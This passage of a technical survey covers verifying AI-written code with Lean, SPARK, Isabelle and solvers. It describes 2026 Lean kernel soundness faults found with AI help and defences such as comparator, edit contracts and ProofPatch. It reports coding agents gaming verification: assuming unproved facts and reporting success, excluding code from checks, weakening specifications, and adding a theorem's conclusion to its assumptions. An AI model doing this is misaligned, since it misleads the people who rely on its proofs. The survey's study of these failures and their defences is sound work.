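### Removing links from the chain

Developers can also remove a component from the trusted base. SampCert, a Lean library that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy, has over 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon uses it in a commercial service. Its developers wrote their own program to turn the Lean code into runnable code, so they have to trust that program instead of the Lean compiler. According to the Lean project, SampCert still generates one common kind of noise more than twice as fast as a widely used library.

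Proving properties of the machine instructions directly would avoid relying on a compiler. The programmer behind ImperialViolet tried this with a formal model of the instructions of 64-bit ARM processors. The plan was for language models to write fast assembly code and prove that it does the same as a slower Lean function. If the proof succeeded, a program could use the fast version without anyone having to trust the language model's optimizations. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the programmer nor several language models could get it to work for larger ones. Even one of the examples supplied with the processor model, a function that counts the 1 bits in a number, needed more memory than the computer had.

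### Security software in SPARK

The largest of these experiments used annotations in a production language. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had coding agents write security software in SPARK, using first OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and then Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The agents wrote the code, contracts and annotations, ran the verifier GNATprove, and revised their work based on its reports. A supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but never wrote code or proofs.

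The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove settled all 49,280 of its proof obligations, as SPARK users call verification conditions. About a tenth of them (5,039) belong to a hash map that a person wrote. The total also says little about how strong the guarantees are, because most of the software has proofs only that it causes no run-time errors:

| Software | Main result of the proofs | Main checks besides proof |
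| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Results match a mathematical model | Published test values |
| Encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers | No run-time errors | Published test values |
| Network protocols (TLS, IKEv2, SSH) | No run-time errors | Mostly connections to other people's software |
| Certificate authority | Parsers follow the file format, no run-time errors elsewhere | Unit tests, use with TLS |
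| Hash map written by a person | Results match a mathematical model | Unit tests |

Philipp describes three episodes in which the proof obligations passed but something was wrong:

| What went wrong | Why the proofs passed | What caught it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, packed two bits into each number at every security level, which is right only for the lowest | The wrong packing causes no run-time error | Published test values for the higher levels |
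| The SSH code swapped two parts of the formula for its encryption keys | The specification did not include the formula | A connection to OpenSSH |
| In ML-KEM, another encryption scheme, the agent told GNATprove to assume what it couldn't prove, and reported success | GNATprove accepts such assumptions | Human review |

The SSH error was particularly hard to see. The correct formula hashes K, H, X and a session identifier in that order, but the agent put X before H. The opening exchange between the two computers still worked because it depends only on H, but the first encrypted message failed. If both computers had run the agent's code, they would have made the same mistake and the messages would have gone through. For the same reason, lean-zip can pass its own round-trip test even if it cannot read files made by other programs.

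A specification of the formula would have helped only if it was correct. The agent wrote both the specifications and the code, so it could have repeated the same misreading of the standard in both. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications along with the prose, which would give the verifier an independent specification to check the code against.

After the ML-KEM episode, Philipp told the agents not to silence failed proofs with assumptions. The agents then began marking code as excluded from GNATprove's checks. An automatic ban on this wouldn't work, because some code, such as code that accesses the network, has to be excluded. A person therefore has to review the exclusions.

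The proofs could not cover some requirements. Encryption code can leak a secret key through the time it takes to run, even if all its results are correct. Philipp used two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to look for such leaks and made the agents' code pass both. This is testing rather than proof, so a leak that the tools never triggered could remain.

The proofs also don't cover anything below the source code. GNATprove's results apply to the SPARK source, but the compiler that turned it into machine code is unverified. One messaging client in the collection has less software beneath it than usual, because instead of a general-purpose operating system it runs on Muen, a small system whose main job is to keep programs separate from each other.

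### How Philipp estimated the saving

Philipp reports that this software took 20 to 40 times less human effort than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from a single comparison. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. With the agents, the work took about 6 hours of supervision, which gives the ratio of 40. Including reviewing the work and preparing the agents' instructions lowers the ratio to about 20.

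Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and it does have several weaknesses:

- It sets one person's working time against another's supervision time. An experienced SPARK developer might have needed much less than six weeks.
- The 240 hours are a conversion from calendar weeks, so they assume full-time work on this task alone.
- It is unclear what the 6 hours include. Philipp writes that the reported hours cover review, but then adds review again to reach the lower ratio.
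- Both versions had proofs only of the absence of run-time errors. The ratio could be quite different for a proof that the results are correct.

Model fees have little effect on the estimated saving. FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees. Philipp estimates that the later modules took similar effort, but there are no hand-written versions to compare them with. There was very likely some saving, since the supervisor wrote none of the code or proofs, but one module is too little evidence to estimate how large it was across the whole collection.

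## Whether an accepted proof can be trusted

The overflow in Lean's runtime left the theorem about lean-zip true, but a fault in the kernel could cause it to accept a false theorem and so certify a faulty patch. A dishonest producer may not need such a fault if the receiver never looks closely at what the kernel accepted.

In their guide to validating proofs, the developers of Lean distinguish honest producers, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead. They count AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is reasonable even if the AI system meant no harm, because the receiver usually can't tell whether it did, and most of the precautions take little effort.

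### What the receiver has to check

Suppose the maintainer of a search library receives the midpoint repair with a Lean proof. The certificate is worth something only if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | How the midpoint certificate could violate it |
| --- | --- |
| The theorem is the one the maintainer agreed to | It covers only the case lo = hi |
| The proof has no gaps | It uses a lemma whose own proof is just `sorry` |
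| The proof makes no unapproved assumptions | It declares as an axiom that lo + hi never exceeds M |
| The producer had no control over the checker | The proof file runs a program that tampers with the check |

Lean's editor puts blue ticks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The ticks show that the proof itself has no gap, but a lemma it uses may still have one. The command `#print axioms` also finds gaps in lemmas, because it lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and Lean records each missing proof as an axiom. A complete proof normally depends on at most three axioms, all standard principles of Lean's logic.

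Patches complicate this test, because a certificate like those in SWE-Proof may rest on callee axioms. The maintainer has to approve each of these and reject any others. Axioms that look harmless one at a time can also contradict each other. In the Matplotlib example, the axiom was that `sampledVertices verts false = verts` for every list `verts`. Suppose the producer adds a second axiom, that `sampledVertices` never returns an empty list. Then `sampledVertices [] false` must be empty by the first axiom and non-empty by the second.

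A single contradiction is enough to prove anything. If 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal and a bound such as lo ≤ mid ≤ hi holds whatever the code computes. A kernel bug that lets someone prove one contradiction therefore puts every theorem at risk, whatever its subject.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an invalid proof that the axiom list exposes. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company found a string function in Lean whose compiled version returned a different result from its logical definition. It used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem got its blue ticks, but the list showed a fourth axiom because the proof relied on native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without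 checking it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault involved about three hours after the report, and fixed the mismatch within five days.

### Comparing the theorem and replaying the proof

The axiom list doesn't show whether the theorem is the right one. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line file that redefines + on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because 1 × 0 is 0, and it needs no unusual axioms, but Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. A producer who redefined ≤ in the same way could make the midpoint theorem meaningless without changing how it looks.

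Lean's developers built a tool called comparator for producers whom the receiver doesn't trust. It works as follows:

1. The receiver writes the theorem, without a proof, in a file that the producer cannot change.
2. Comparator builds the producer's files in a sandbox, which keeps any code in them away from the rest of the computer. It then exports the finished proof as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the exported theorem matches the receiver's.
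4. It replays the exported proof through Lean's kernel, an independent checker, or both.

The sandbox matters because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes it. If one of those programs took over the receiver's computer, no later check on that computer could be trusted. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers already uses comparator to verify every submission.

An independent checker is a separate program that applies the same logical rules. Comparator supports one, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself so that people could prove theorems about the checker (*Lean4Lean*, 2024). It ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and could check all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

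The midpoint theorem refers to a function `mid`, and if the producer supplies its definition, that function may differ from the code in the patch. The maintainer should therefore put the patched code, or a model that a trusted tool has extracted from it, in the receiver's file alongside the theorem, and leave only the proof to the producer. Necula and Lee's operating system likewise derived the verification condition from the code it had received.

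Some assumptions remain even then. Comparator and its sandbox must work, and the receiver must have written the right theorem, since a proof of a weak specification passes all of these checks. Lean's logic must also be consistent. Mathematicians have shown that it is consistent if a well-studied extension of standard set theory is, so this is probably the safest of the assumptions. The last assumption, which events in 2026 tested, is that no false proof gets past every checker the receiver uses.

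### The faults of 2026

For many years, people found very few faults that could make Lean accept a false theorem. That changed in 2026, according to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, because AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner, who works on Lean, adds that other proof assistants had the same experience. In Rocq, people working with Claude found seven faults. In Lean, the trouble began in July:

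| Fixed on | What was wrong | Who found it | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 July | The kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on some inputs to a data type | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | An older version did |
| 21 August | The kernel's answer to a question could depend on which questions came before | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | No |
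| 21 August | The kernel misjudged whether some expressions were propositions | Not reported, but OpenAI's internal models generated an exploit | Yes |

Lean's developers worried least about the first fault. To exploit it, a hostile program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and the Lean (2026) release notes point out that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Anyone using comparator was safe from this fault.

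The second fault got past comparator. On 25 July, Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's proof had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

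Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. De Moura's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains the failure. While processing certain data types, the kernel checked an internal copy that was missing some inputs, so it never checked those inputs. Nanoda did check them, but the older version had an unrelated bug. Kumar's proof used an expression that the kernel failed to inspect and the older nanoda wrongly accepted.

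The developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. Nanoda's own fault had been fixed a week earlier, after Jeremy Chen reported it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that several people now had access to models strong enough to find such faults.

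Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the Collatz fault, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the bad input. The proof had to bypass that stage by sending its definition straight to the kernel. An honest AI system that makes a mistake in a proof is therefore very unlikely to trigger a fault like this.

After July, the developers searched the kernel for related problems. The Lean notes of 10 August list twelve kernel changes. Five of them fix faults that could let a false theorem through, including the two from July, and two of the five could also get a false proof past comparator if it used only Lean's kernel. The notes for the next version, eleven days later, list the two August faults shown in the table and a memory error in Lean's runtime. An attacker could use the memory error to produce a false proof on a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory. It didn't affect Nanoda,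 which does not use that runtime. The new version also checks some of the rules that the kernel generates and previously accepted unchecked.

### Whether a second checker is enough

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes the usual argument for using several checkers, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is persuasive for accidental errors. If two unrelated checkers each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, both would accept a randomly chosen faulty proof one time in a million.

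A hostile producer who knows of a fault in each checker can deliberately build a proof that exploits both, as the Collatz proof did, and it will succeed every time. Protection against such a producer therefore depends on how hard these faults are to find, and AI models have made finding them easier. "This is going to keep happening," de Moura wrote of the Collatz case in a comment that Openwall quotes.

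Considerable evidence still supports the more reassuring view. Nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the first August fault. Up-to-date versions of nanoda also rejected the Collatz proof, and lean4lean probably does not have the August fault that nanoda missed. The people who found these faults reported them, and repairs came quickly. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

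But repair time is measured from the report, so it doesn't include how long the fault had already been there, and a repair doesn't help a receiver who hasn't updated. In less than a month, two false proofs passed both Lean's kernel and some version of nanoda. The checkers were also less independent than they seemed. Part of lean4lean is a translation of the official kernel's code, so lean4lean had the Collatz fault too.

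Since then, the number of checkers has grown. Lean's Kernel Arena tests them on a shared collection of valid and invalid proofs, and by late November it had 36 entries, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. Lean's kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but the collection can only test for faults that somebody has thought of. Several entries are versions of the same program, so there are far fewer than 36 independent checkers.

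Breitner argues that the real solution is a checker with its own proof of correctness, and wrote one called con-leche. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), which reprints a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that con-leche's proof guarantees it cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. The same holds for a related checker, con-ron. This would rule out whole classes of faults like those in the table, including undiscovered ones.

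The proof about con-leche does not rule out every error. If a faulty kernel checked that proof, the guarantee might not hold. Con-leche is written in Lean, so it also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the August memory error was. A verified checker may also decline a proof, neither accepting nor rejecting it. In the Kernel Arena, con-leche declined three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. This is safe, but it could leave a correct patch without a certificate.

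A receiver needs more protection when the producer is more likely to look for a fault. Coding agents have sometimes got around weak checks, but Breitner had not yet seen one try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Comparator with current versions of two checkers therefore seems enough for a routine patch, but a verified checker is worth adding for code that attackers would pay to get accepted.

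### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859. It states that the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The proof has about 17 million lines. According to a guess in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this is more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

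A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The evidence covers the same four conditions that a patch certificate has to meet:

| Condition | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The agreed theorem | The statement is in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two tools confirmed that the proof is of exactly that statement |
| No gaps, no unapproved assumptions | The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
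| A checker outside the producer's control | The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code to run |
| A valid proof | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it |

The axiom check comes from Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a log kept at MIT. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte, to check that the theorem used the real definitions. Nanoda checked the whole export in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which comes from the same company as the proof, but dozens of other people compiled the library and got the same export.

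Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string fault behind the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. This doesn't matter here, because exploiting that fault requires native evaluation, which would have shown up as a fourth axiom.

By early December, the communities had certified the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims a more general version. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that some full replays in Sutherland's log were still running on 22 November. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and the mathematician James Maynard said that nobody fully understood the proof yet. The case that the theorem is true therefore depends almost entirely on the checkers.

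That is also how a patch certificate is supposed to work, and the short time needed to check 17 million lines is encouraging. But the conditions were much better than for a typical patch. The statement is short, contains no code from the producer, and had been available for experts to examine. A patch usually has a new specification that one or two people have read, and perhaps a model of the code and some callee axioms. Few receivers can call on dozens of volunteers.

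A false certificate for a patch would also attract less suspicion. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture was sensational, so people looked for a mistake and found it within three days. If someone had used the same fault to prove an ordinary patch correct, people would have expected the result and had little reason to check it.

### When a solver gives the verdict

Dafny, Verus and SPARK usually produce no written proof that another program could check. The receiver should rerun the verifier, because the producer may have misreported the result. But rerunning it uses the same program to derive the verification conditions and the same solver to decide them, so a fault in either will lead to the same wrong answer.

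| | Proof assistant | Solver-based verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it the agreed statement? | Comparator checks it against the receiver's file | The receiver compares the contracts in the code |
| Are there gaps or new assumptions? | `#print axioms` lists them | The receiver looks for assumptions and for code excluded from verification |
| Can another program confirm the result? | Yes, by replaying the same proof | Another solver can try, but has to find its own proof |

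A different solver may time out on a true condition, so its failure proves little. If it succeeds, that confirms the condition but doesn't show that the verifier derived the right condition from the code. Philipp also found that agents have marked code as excluded from verification, which a second solver would not detect.

Solver-based results still have value. Someone would have to find an exploitable fault in the verifier or solver to get a wrong patch through, and for most patches a weak specification is a more likely problem. But the receiver has no equivalent of nanoda for checking the result independently.

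Some solvers can record their reasoning for a separate program to check. *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) checks these records for problems stated as inequalities over variables that are each 0 or 1, such as 2x + y + z ≥ 2. Szeider proved the checker correct in Lean, and a successful check produces a Lean theorem that other proofs can use. The method handles proofs with tens of thousands of steps, which would exhaust the computer's memory if Lean had to construct each step in full.

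The checker runs as compiled code (native evaluation), which makes Lean's compiler part of the trusted base. Lean's own tactic for problems about machine numbers, `bv_decide`, also relies on the compiler, and it would be a natural choice for the midpoint conditions. Lean's developers consider such uses generally trustworthy because the code involved is fixed and experts have vetted it. However, independent checkers can't run Lean's compiler, so they can't confirm these proofs. A receiver who wants a second checker to replay every step has to ask for a proof without native evaluation, which may be much larger or take longer to produce.

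## Keeping proofs valid when the code changes again

A proof covers one version of the code. When someone patches the code again, the checker has to run again, and it may reject the old proof even if the new code is correct. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, counts maintaining proofs among the biggest burdens of formal proof, because even a small change to a data type can break many of them.

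### Four effects of a patch

Take the repaired midpoint line, `mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, with its proof that lo ≤ mid ≤ hi whenever 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi. The next patch can affect that proof in four ways:

| Effect | Example | What has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proof still passes | The line becomes `mid = hi - (hi - lo) / 2`, and a solver proves the new conditions | Nothing |
| The proof fails although the code is right | `(hi - lo) / 2` moves into a helper function that the proof doesn't mention | Someone repairs the proof |
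| The proof fails because the code is wrong | The line goes back to `(lo + hi) / 2` | Someone repairs the code |
| The specification no longer fits | `hi` now marks the first position after the range, so `mid` must stay below it | People agree on a new specification, then someone proves it |

A proof that still passes shows only that the new code meets the old specification. In the first example, the old line returned 0 for `lo` = 0 and `hi` = 1, and the new one returns 1. The postcondition allows both, so if the difference matters, the project also needs a proof that the old and new code are equivalent.

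When the specification no longer fits, the checker may not report anything. In the last example, the midpoint line hasn't changed, so its old proof still passes. If the surrounding search has no proof of its own, the checker gives no warning.

When a proof fails, a solver can sometimes produce a counterexample showing that the code is wrong, as it can for `(lo + hi) / 2`. Otherwise someone has to find out why the proof failed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe such a case from xv6, a small teaching operating system whose kernel they verified with AI agents. The proof about the function that frees a finished process failed because of a real bug in the kernel: the function changed a field without holding the lock that protects it.

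### How easily a correct change breaks a proof

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often a correct change breaks a proof. They took tasks from Verina, a Lean benchmark, and automatically rewrote the programs in five ways. They kept the 458 variants that were proved in Lean to always return the same result as the original. They then checked the old proofs against the new programs, leaving the specifications and proofs unchanged.

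The table shows the average percentage of variants on which a proof still passed. The human-written proofs came with the benchmark, and the AI-written ones came from three small models that specialize in Lean.

| Change to the program | Human-written proofs | AI-written proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the whole result a temporary name | 100 | 100 |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2.2 | 10.0–25.0 |
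| Swap the operands of an operation such as + | 18.2 | 54.5–60.6 |
| Negate a condition and swap its branches | 66.7 | 87.5–100 |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18.2 | 20.0–25.0 |

Moving code into a helper function is a routine change, but it broke nearly all of the human-written proofs. Most of these proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. After the change, that definition is just a call to the helper, so the next step of the proof has nothing to apply to.

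Such a failure is less serious than it looks. In 109 of 139 cases that Mandiga and Li tried to repair, adding the helper's name to one existing step was enough. A coding agent that reads the error message should be able to make this change easily.

No style of proof stayed valid after every change. Some AI-written proofs first state that the function equals a certain expression and have Lean confirm this by computation. These proofs still passed in all six tasks where the only change to the program was an added helper, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other styles. But they failed in all three tasks where operands or branches were swapped, while proofs that simplify the function first still passed in 17 of 19.

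The human-written proofs were only meant to show that the benchmark's tasks were solvable, so they are not a fair basis for comparing people with models. Most of the programs were also very short, and the failures may be harder to repair in longer ones.

### Which callers need a new proof

A patch to one function need not affect the proofs about the rest of the program. Suppose `lookup` calls `search`, and `search` calls `mid`. The proof about `search` can rely on the contract of `mid`, meaning its precondition and postcondition, without depending on the body of `mid`, and the proof about `lookup` can rely on the contract of `search` in the same way.

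| Patch | Functions that need a new proof |
| --- | --- |
| `mid` gets a new body but keeps its contract | `mid` |
| `mid` now also guarantees the exact midpoint | `mid` |
| `mid` now requires lo < hi instead of lo ≤ hi | `mid` and `search` |
| `search` now returns −2 instead of −1 when the array is empty | `search` and `lookup` |

In the third row, `search` may call `mid` when only one element is left (`lo` = `hi`), a call the new precondition forbids. Someone has to handle that case separately in `search` and prove `search` correct again. If `search` still meets its own contract, `lookup` needs no new proof. In general, callers are unaffected if the new precondition accepts everything the old one did and the new postcondition guarantees at least as much.

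Dafny enforces this separation for methods. In Lean, a proof about `search` can depend on the body of `mid`, in which case changing that body may break the proof.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on the same separation in a much harder case. Their proofs are about the compiled kernel, so they don't depend on the compiler, but any change to the source code can move functions to new addresses and alter instructions throughout the program. Each kernel function therefore has separate files for its specification, its instructions, its proof, and the connection between that proof and those of the functions it calls. Scripts regenerate the instruction files after each change.

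The project moved to a new version of the xv6 source 26 times. In the 25 updates with recorded times, the agent needed a median of 35 minutes and two prompts from a person to get all the proofs to pass again. The quickest update took 2 minutes. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the new C code contained an additional check and a specification had to change along with the addresses. The typical update changed 2,822 lines of specifications and proofs, and most of these changes were mechanical. According to the paper, human proof engineers would probably not have been willing to do this after every recompilation.

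### Repairing a proof without changing the theorem

In proof repair, an agent receives the changed code, the broken proof and the checker's report, then repeatedly edits the proof and reruns the checker. It must not change the code or the specification. *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark for concurrent Rust programs, sets this rule for its tasks.

Early in the xv6 project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier. Some made postconditions meaningless. According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, moving the specifications into separate files made it much clearer to the agents what they could edit.

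Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, enforce the rule with a separate program. Before the repair, a developer writes an edit contract. (This is different from a function's contract.) It names the theorem to be proved, the region of the file that the model may edit, and some forbidden commands. If R is the original project and R′ the repaired one, then

Accept(R, R′) = Build(R′) and Conforms(R, R′)

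Build means that Isabelle accepts the new project. Conforms means that:

- every byte outside the permitted region is the same in R and R′
- the theorem still exists under its name
- R′ contains no forbidden command, such as `sorry` or `axiomatization`, which adds an axiom

Isabelle cannot perform the second check by itself because it is given only R′. A project with a weakened theorem can still be valid, so only a comparison with R shows that somebody changed the task.

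Woodcock and colleagues tested this on twelve broken proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Six were real failures from the history of their own projects. For the other six, they removed a proof that had worked. The 180 runs ended as follows, apart from three in which the model's output was unusable:

| | Stayed inside the permitted region | Changed protected text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isabelle accepted the result | 138 valid repairs | 6 false successes |
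| Isabelle rejected the result | 31 safe failures | 2 rejected violations |

In one of the false successes, the model added the theorem's conclusion to its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. In the other five, it deleted text around the proof, outside the region it was allowed to edit. The checker rejects any change outside that region, even to spacing, so its rejections don't show that these deletions did harm.

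How the model worked made a difference:

| Attempts and information | Valid repairs in 36 runs | False successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, without Isabelle's error message | 22 | 0 |
| One attempt, with the error message | 24 | 0 |
| Up to four attempts, with the error message from the start | 31 | 3 |
| Up to four attempts, with error messages only after failures | 32 | 3 |
| Up to four attempts, but the model could return only the proof | 29 | 0 |

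More attempts mostly made the model more reliable on proofs that it could already repair some of the time. It failed on the same theorem in every run. With four attempts, it repaired every removed proof in every run, but only 11 to 14 of 18 runs on the real failures succeeded.

The last row of the table is the most useful for patches. When the model could return only a proof, it could not alter the theorem, and this restriction reduced the number of successful repairs by at most three out of 36. The sample is too small to tell whether that difference is real. Some repairs need a new lemma outside the proof, and for those Woodcock and colleagues recommend that the developer explicitly widen the region the model may edit.

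An edit contract compares two versions, so it matters which version serves as the original. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project that began with nine files of definitions and theorem statements. The developers explored the proofs with ChatGPT, and when they later compared the result with their first outline, they found that definitions, assumptions and even the main claims had changed, though each edit had seemed acceptable at the time. A project that checks each patch only against the previous version could miss such drift.

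### When the specification has to change

An edit contract that protects the specification does not help when the specification is out of date. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) reports on such a case, a patch to CertiGC, which is a verified garbage collector written in C. A garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer uses. CertiGC sorts objects by age and usually examines only the young ones, because most objects are needed only briefly.

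The original proof assumed that no old object points to a young one. This was true as long as programs could not modify an object after creating it. The new version allows modification, so a program can make an old object x point to a young object y. If the collector examines only young objects, it may miss this pointer and free y while x still points to it. The new code therefore records the location of every such pointer and checks those locations during each collection.

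Keeping the old assumption would have made the proof easier, but the theorem would then have excluded the programs the patch was written for. OpenAI's Codex proposed requiring instead that every pointer from an old object to a young one be on record. Wang judged this to be the right condition, and Codex helped repair the proofs. The main theorem still states that the collector preserves everything the program can reach.

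Rocq accepted that theorem before the work was finished. A later audit found the old assumption still in part of the specification for the C code and removed it. The proof checker had not flagged it because an unnecessary precondition does not make a proof invalid.

### Keeping human reviews up to date

Reviewers don't want to reread a specification after every patch, but a theorem's wording can stay the same while a definition it relies on changes. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) presents a tool that works out which reviews of Lean statements are still valid.

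Their example is a function that forces a number x into the range from `lo` to `hi`:

`clamp lo hi x = max lo (min hi x)`

One theorem states that if `lo ≤ hi`, the result is at most `hi`. A reviewer can ask ProofPatch whether the condition `lo ≤ hi` is needed. The tool removes it and finds a counterexample. When `lo` = 1, `hi` = 0 and `x` = 1, the result is 1, which is more than `hi`. The reviewer then accepts the theorem, and ProofPatch stores the decision as a receipt. The reviewer can also lock a theorem statement or a definition, which blocks any patch that changes it.

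Later, a patch changes the function to `min hi (max lo x)`. The two versions agree whenever lo ≤ hi, but `clamp 5 0 7` used to return 5 and now returns 0. All the proofs still pass, but ProofPatch blocks the patch because the reviewer had locked the definition of `clamp`. It also sends six of the file's seven receipts back for review. Three of those six concern theorems that never mention `clamp` but are about a function `score`, which calls `clamp`.

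To find these connections, ProofPatch computes a fingerprint R(d) for each theorem or definition d:

R(d) = H(F(d), {(u, R(u)) : u ∈ D(d)})

Here F(d) is a fingerprint of d itself, D(d) is the set of project definitions that d refers to, and H is a hash function, which turns data into a short code that almost certainly changes if the data does. Because R(d) includes the fingerprints of everything d refers to, a change to `clamp` also changes the fingerprint of every theorem about `score`. The fingerprints leave out proofs, since the kernel checks those. They use Lean's internal form of each statement, so a change of notation doesn't affect them. If a fingerprint does change, ProofPatch uses Lean's kernel to check whether the old and new versions are equal by definition, and keeps the receipt if they are.

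Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of files in Mathlib. There were no real reviews to use, so they gave every theorem an artificial receipt, 12,898 in all. They compared ProofPatch with simpler methods that look only at the source text:

| When the method asks for a new review | Receipts sent back | Sent back needlessly | Changes missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
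| The text of the theorem changed | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Anything in the file changed | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| The text of the theorem, or of a definition behind it, changed | 308 | 237 | 47 |
| The same, or a nearby setting changed | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| ProofPatch | 118 | 0 | 0 |

ProofPatch's score is perfect partly because the researchers used the same test as ProofPatch to decide whether a change was real, which is whether Lean's internal terms were no longer equal by definition. A person might have found some of the 118 reviews unnecessary. For instance, one commit changed how Lean interpreted a definition whose text had stayed the same, and 26 theorems went back for review although they still stated the same facts. The comparison with text-based methods is more informative, since those either missed many changes or required far more work.

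In a second experiment, Che and colleagues asked the model Qwen3.5-122B to repair proofs or to prove locked statements, most of them false. In 344 runs, ProofPatch never accepted a file that changed a locked statement or left out a proof, but it had to reject only 13 such files. The test was not very demanding, because the model usually gave up or returned code that didn't compile.

The method has a drawback for patches that doesn't show up in a mathematics library. A theorem about `search` refers to `search`, so someone must review the theorem again after any real change to the function, even if the reviewer cared only about the postcondition. A project could avoid this by defining the postcondition separately and reviewing that definition. A new version of Lean or of a library the project uses also invalidates every receipt on the file.

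### Faults in a verified compiler

A bug fix in a verified program may require both new code and a new proof. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, studied such repairs in Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote in Lean under human supervision. Each of Axon's optimizations produces a certificate that its output behaves like its input, and a checker tests the certificate. If the checker rejects it, Axon discards the optimization. The optimizations have no proofs of their own, but the checker has one showing that whatever it accepts is correct.

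Rinard had Claude Code with Opus 4.8 write programs that tested Axon with random inputs. For each fault they found, an agent received a record of the failure, repaired the code and any affected proofs, and tested again. It made 23 repairs:

| Part of the compiler | Repairs | Example of a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model of the processor, and the part that writes assembly code | 5 | The model put negative floating-point numbers in reverse order |
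| Optimizations and their certificates | 6 | An optimization could overwrite a value that the program still needed |
| Certificate checker | 8 | The checker rejected correct certificates |
| Parser, and the part that prints source code | 4 | The parser expected one line of variable declarations, but the printer wrote several |

None of these faults contradicted a theorem. Axon's proofs assume that the processor behaves like the model, so they were valid but did not apply to a processor that compared numbers differently. The faulty optimizations did no damage because the checker had rejected their certificates. All eight faults in the checker made it too strict, which its theorem does not rule out because it covers only what the checker accepts.

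In one of these eight cases, an optimization had moved a constant out of a loop, so that a division such as 7 / y became c / y with c = 7. To rule out new divisions by zero, the checker required the original program to contain a variable corresponding to c, even though only y can cause one. The agent relaxed the rule, which added 7 lines of code and 29 lines of proof.

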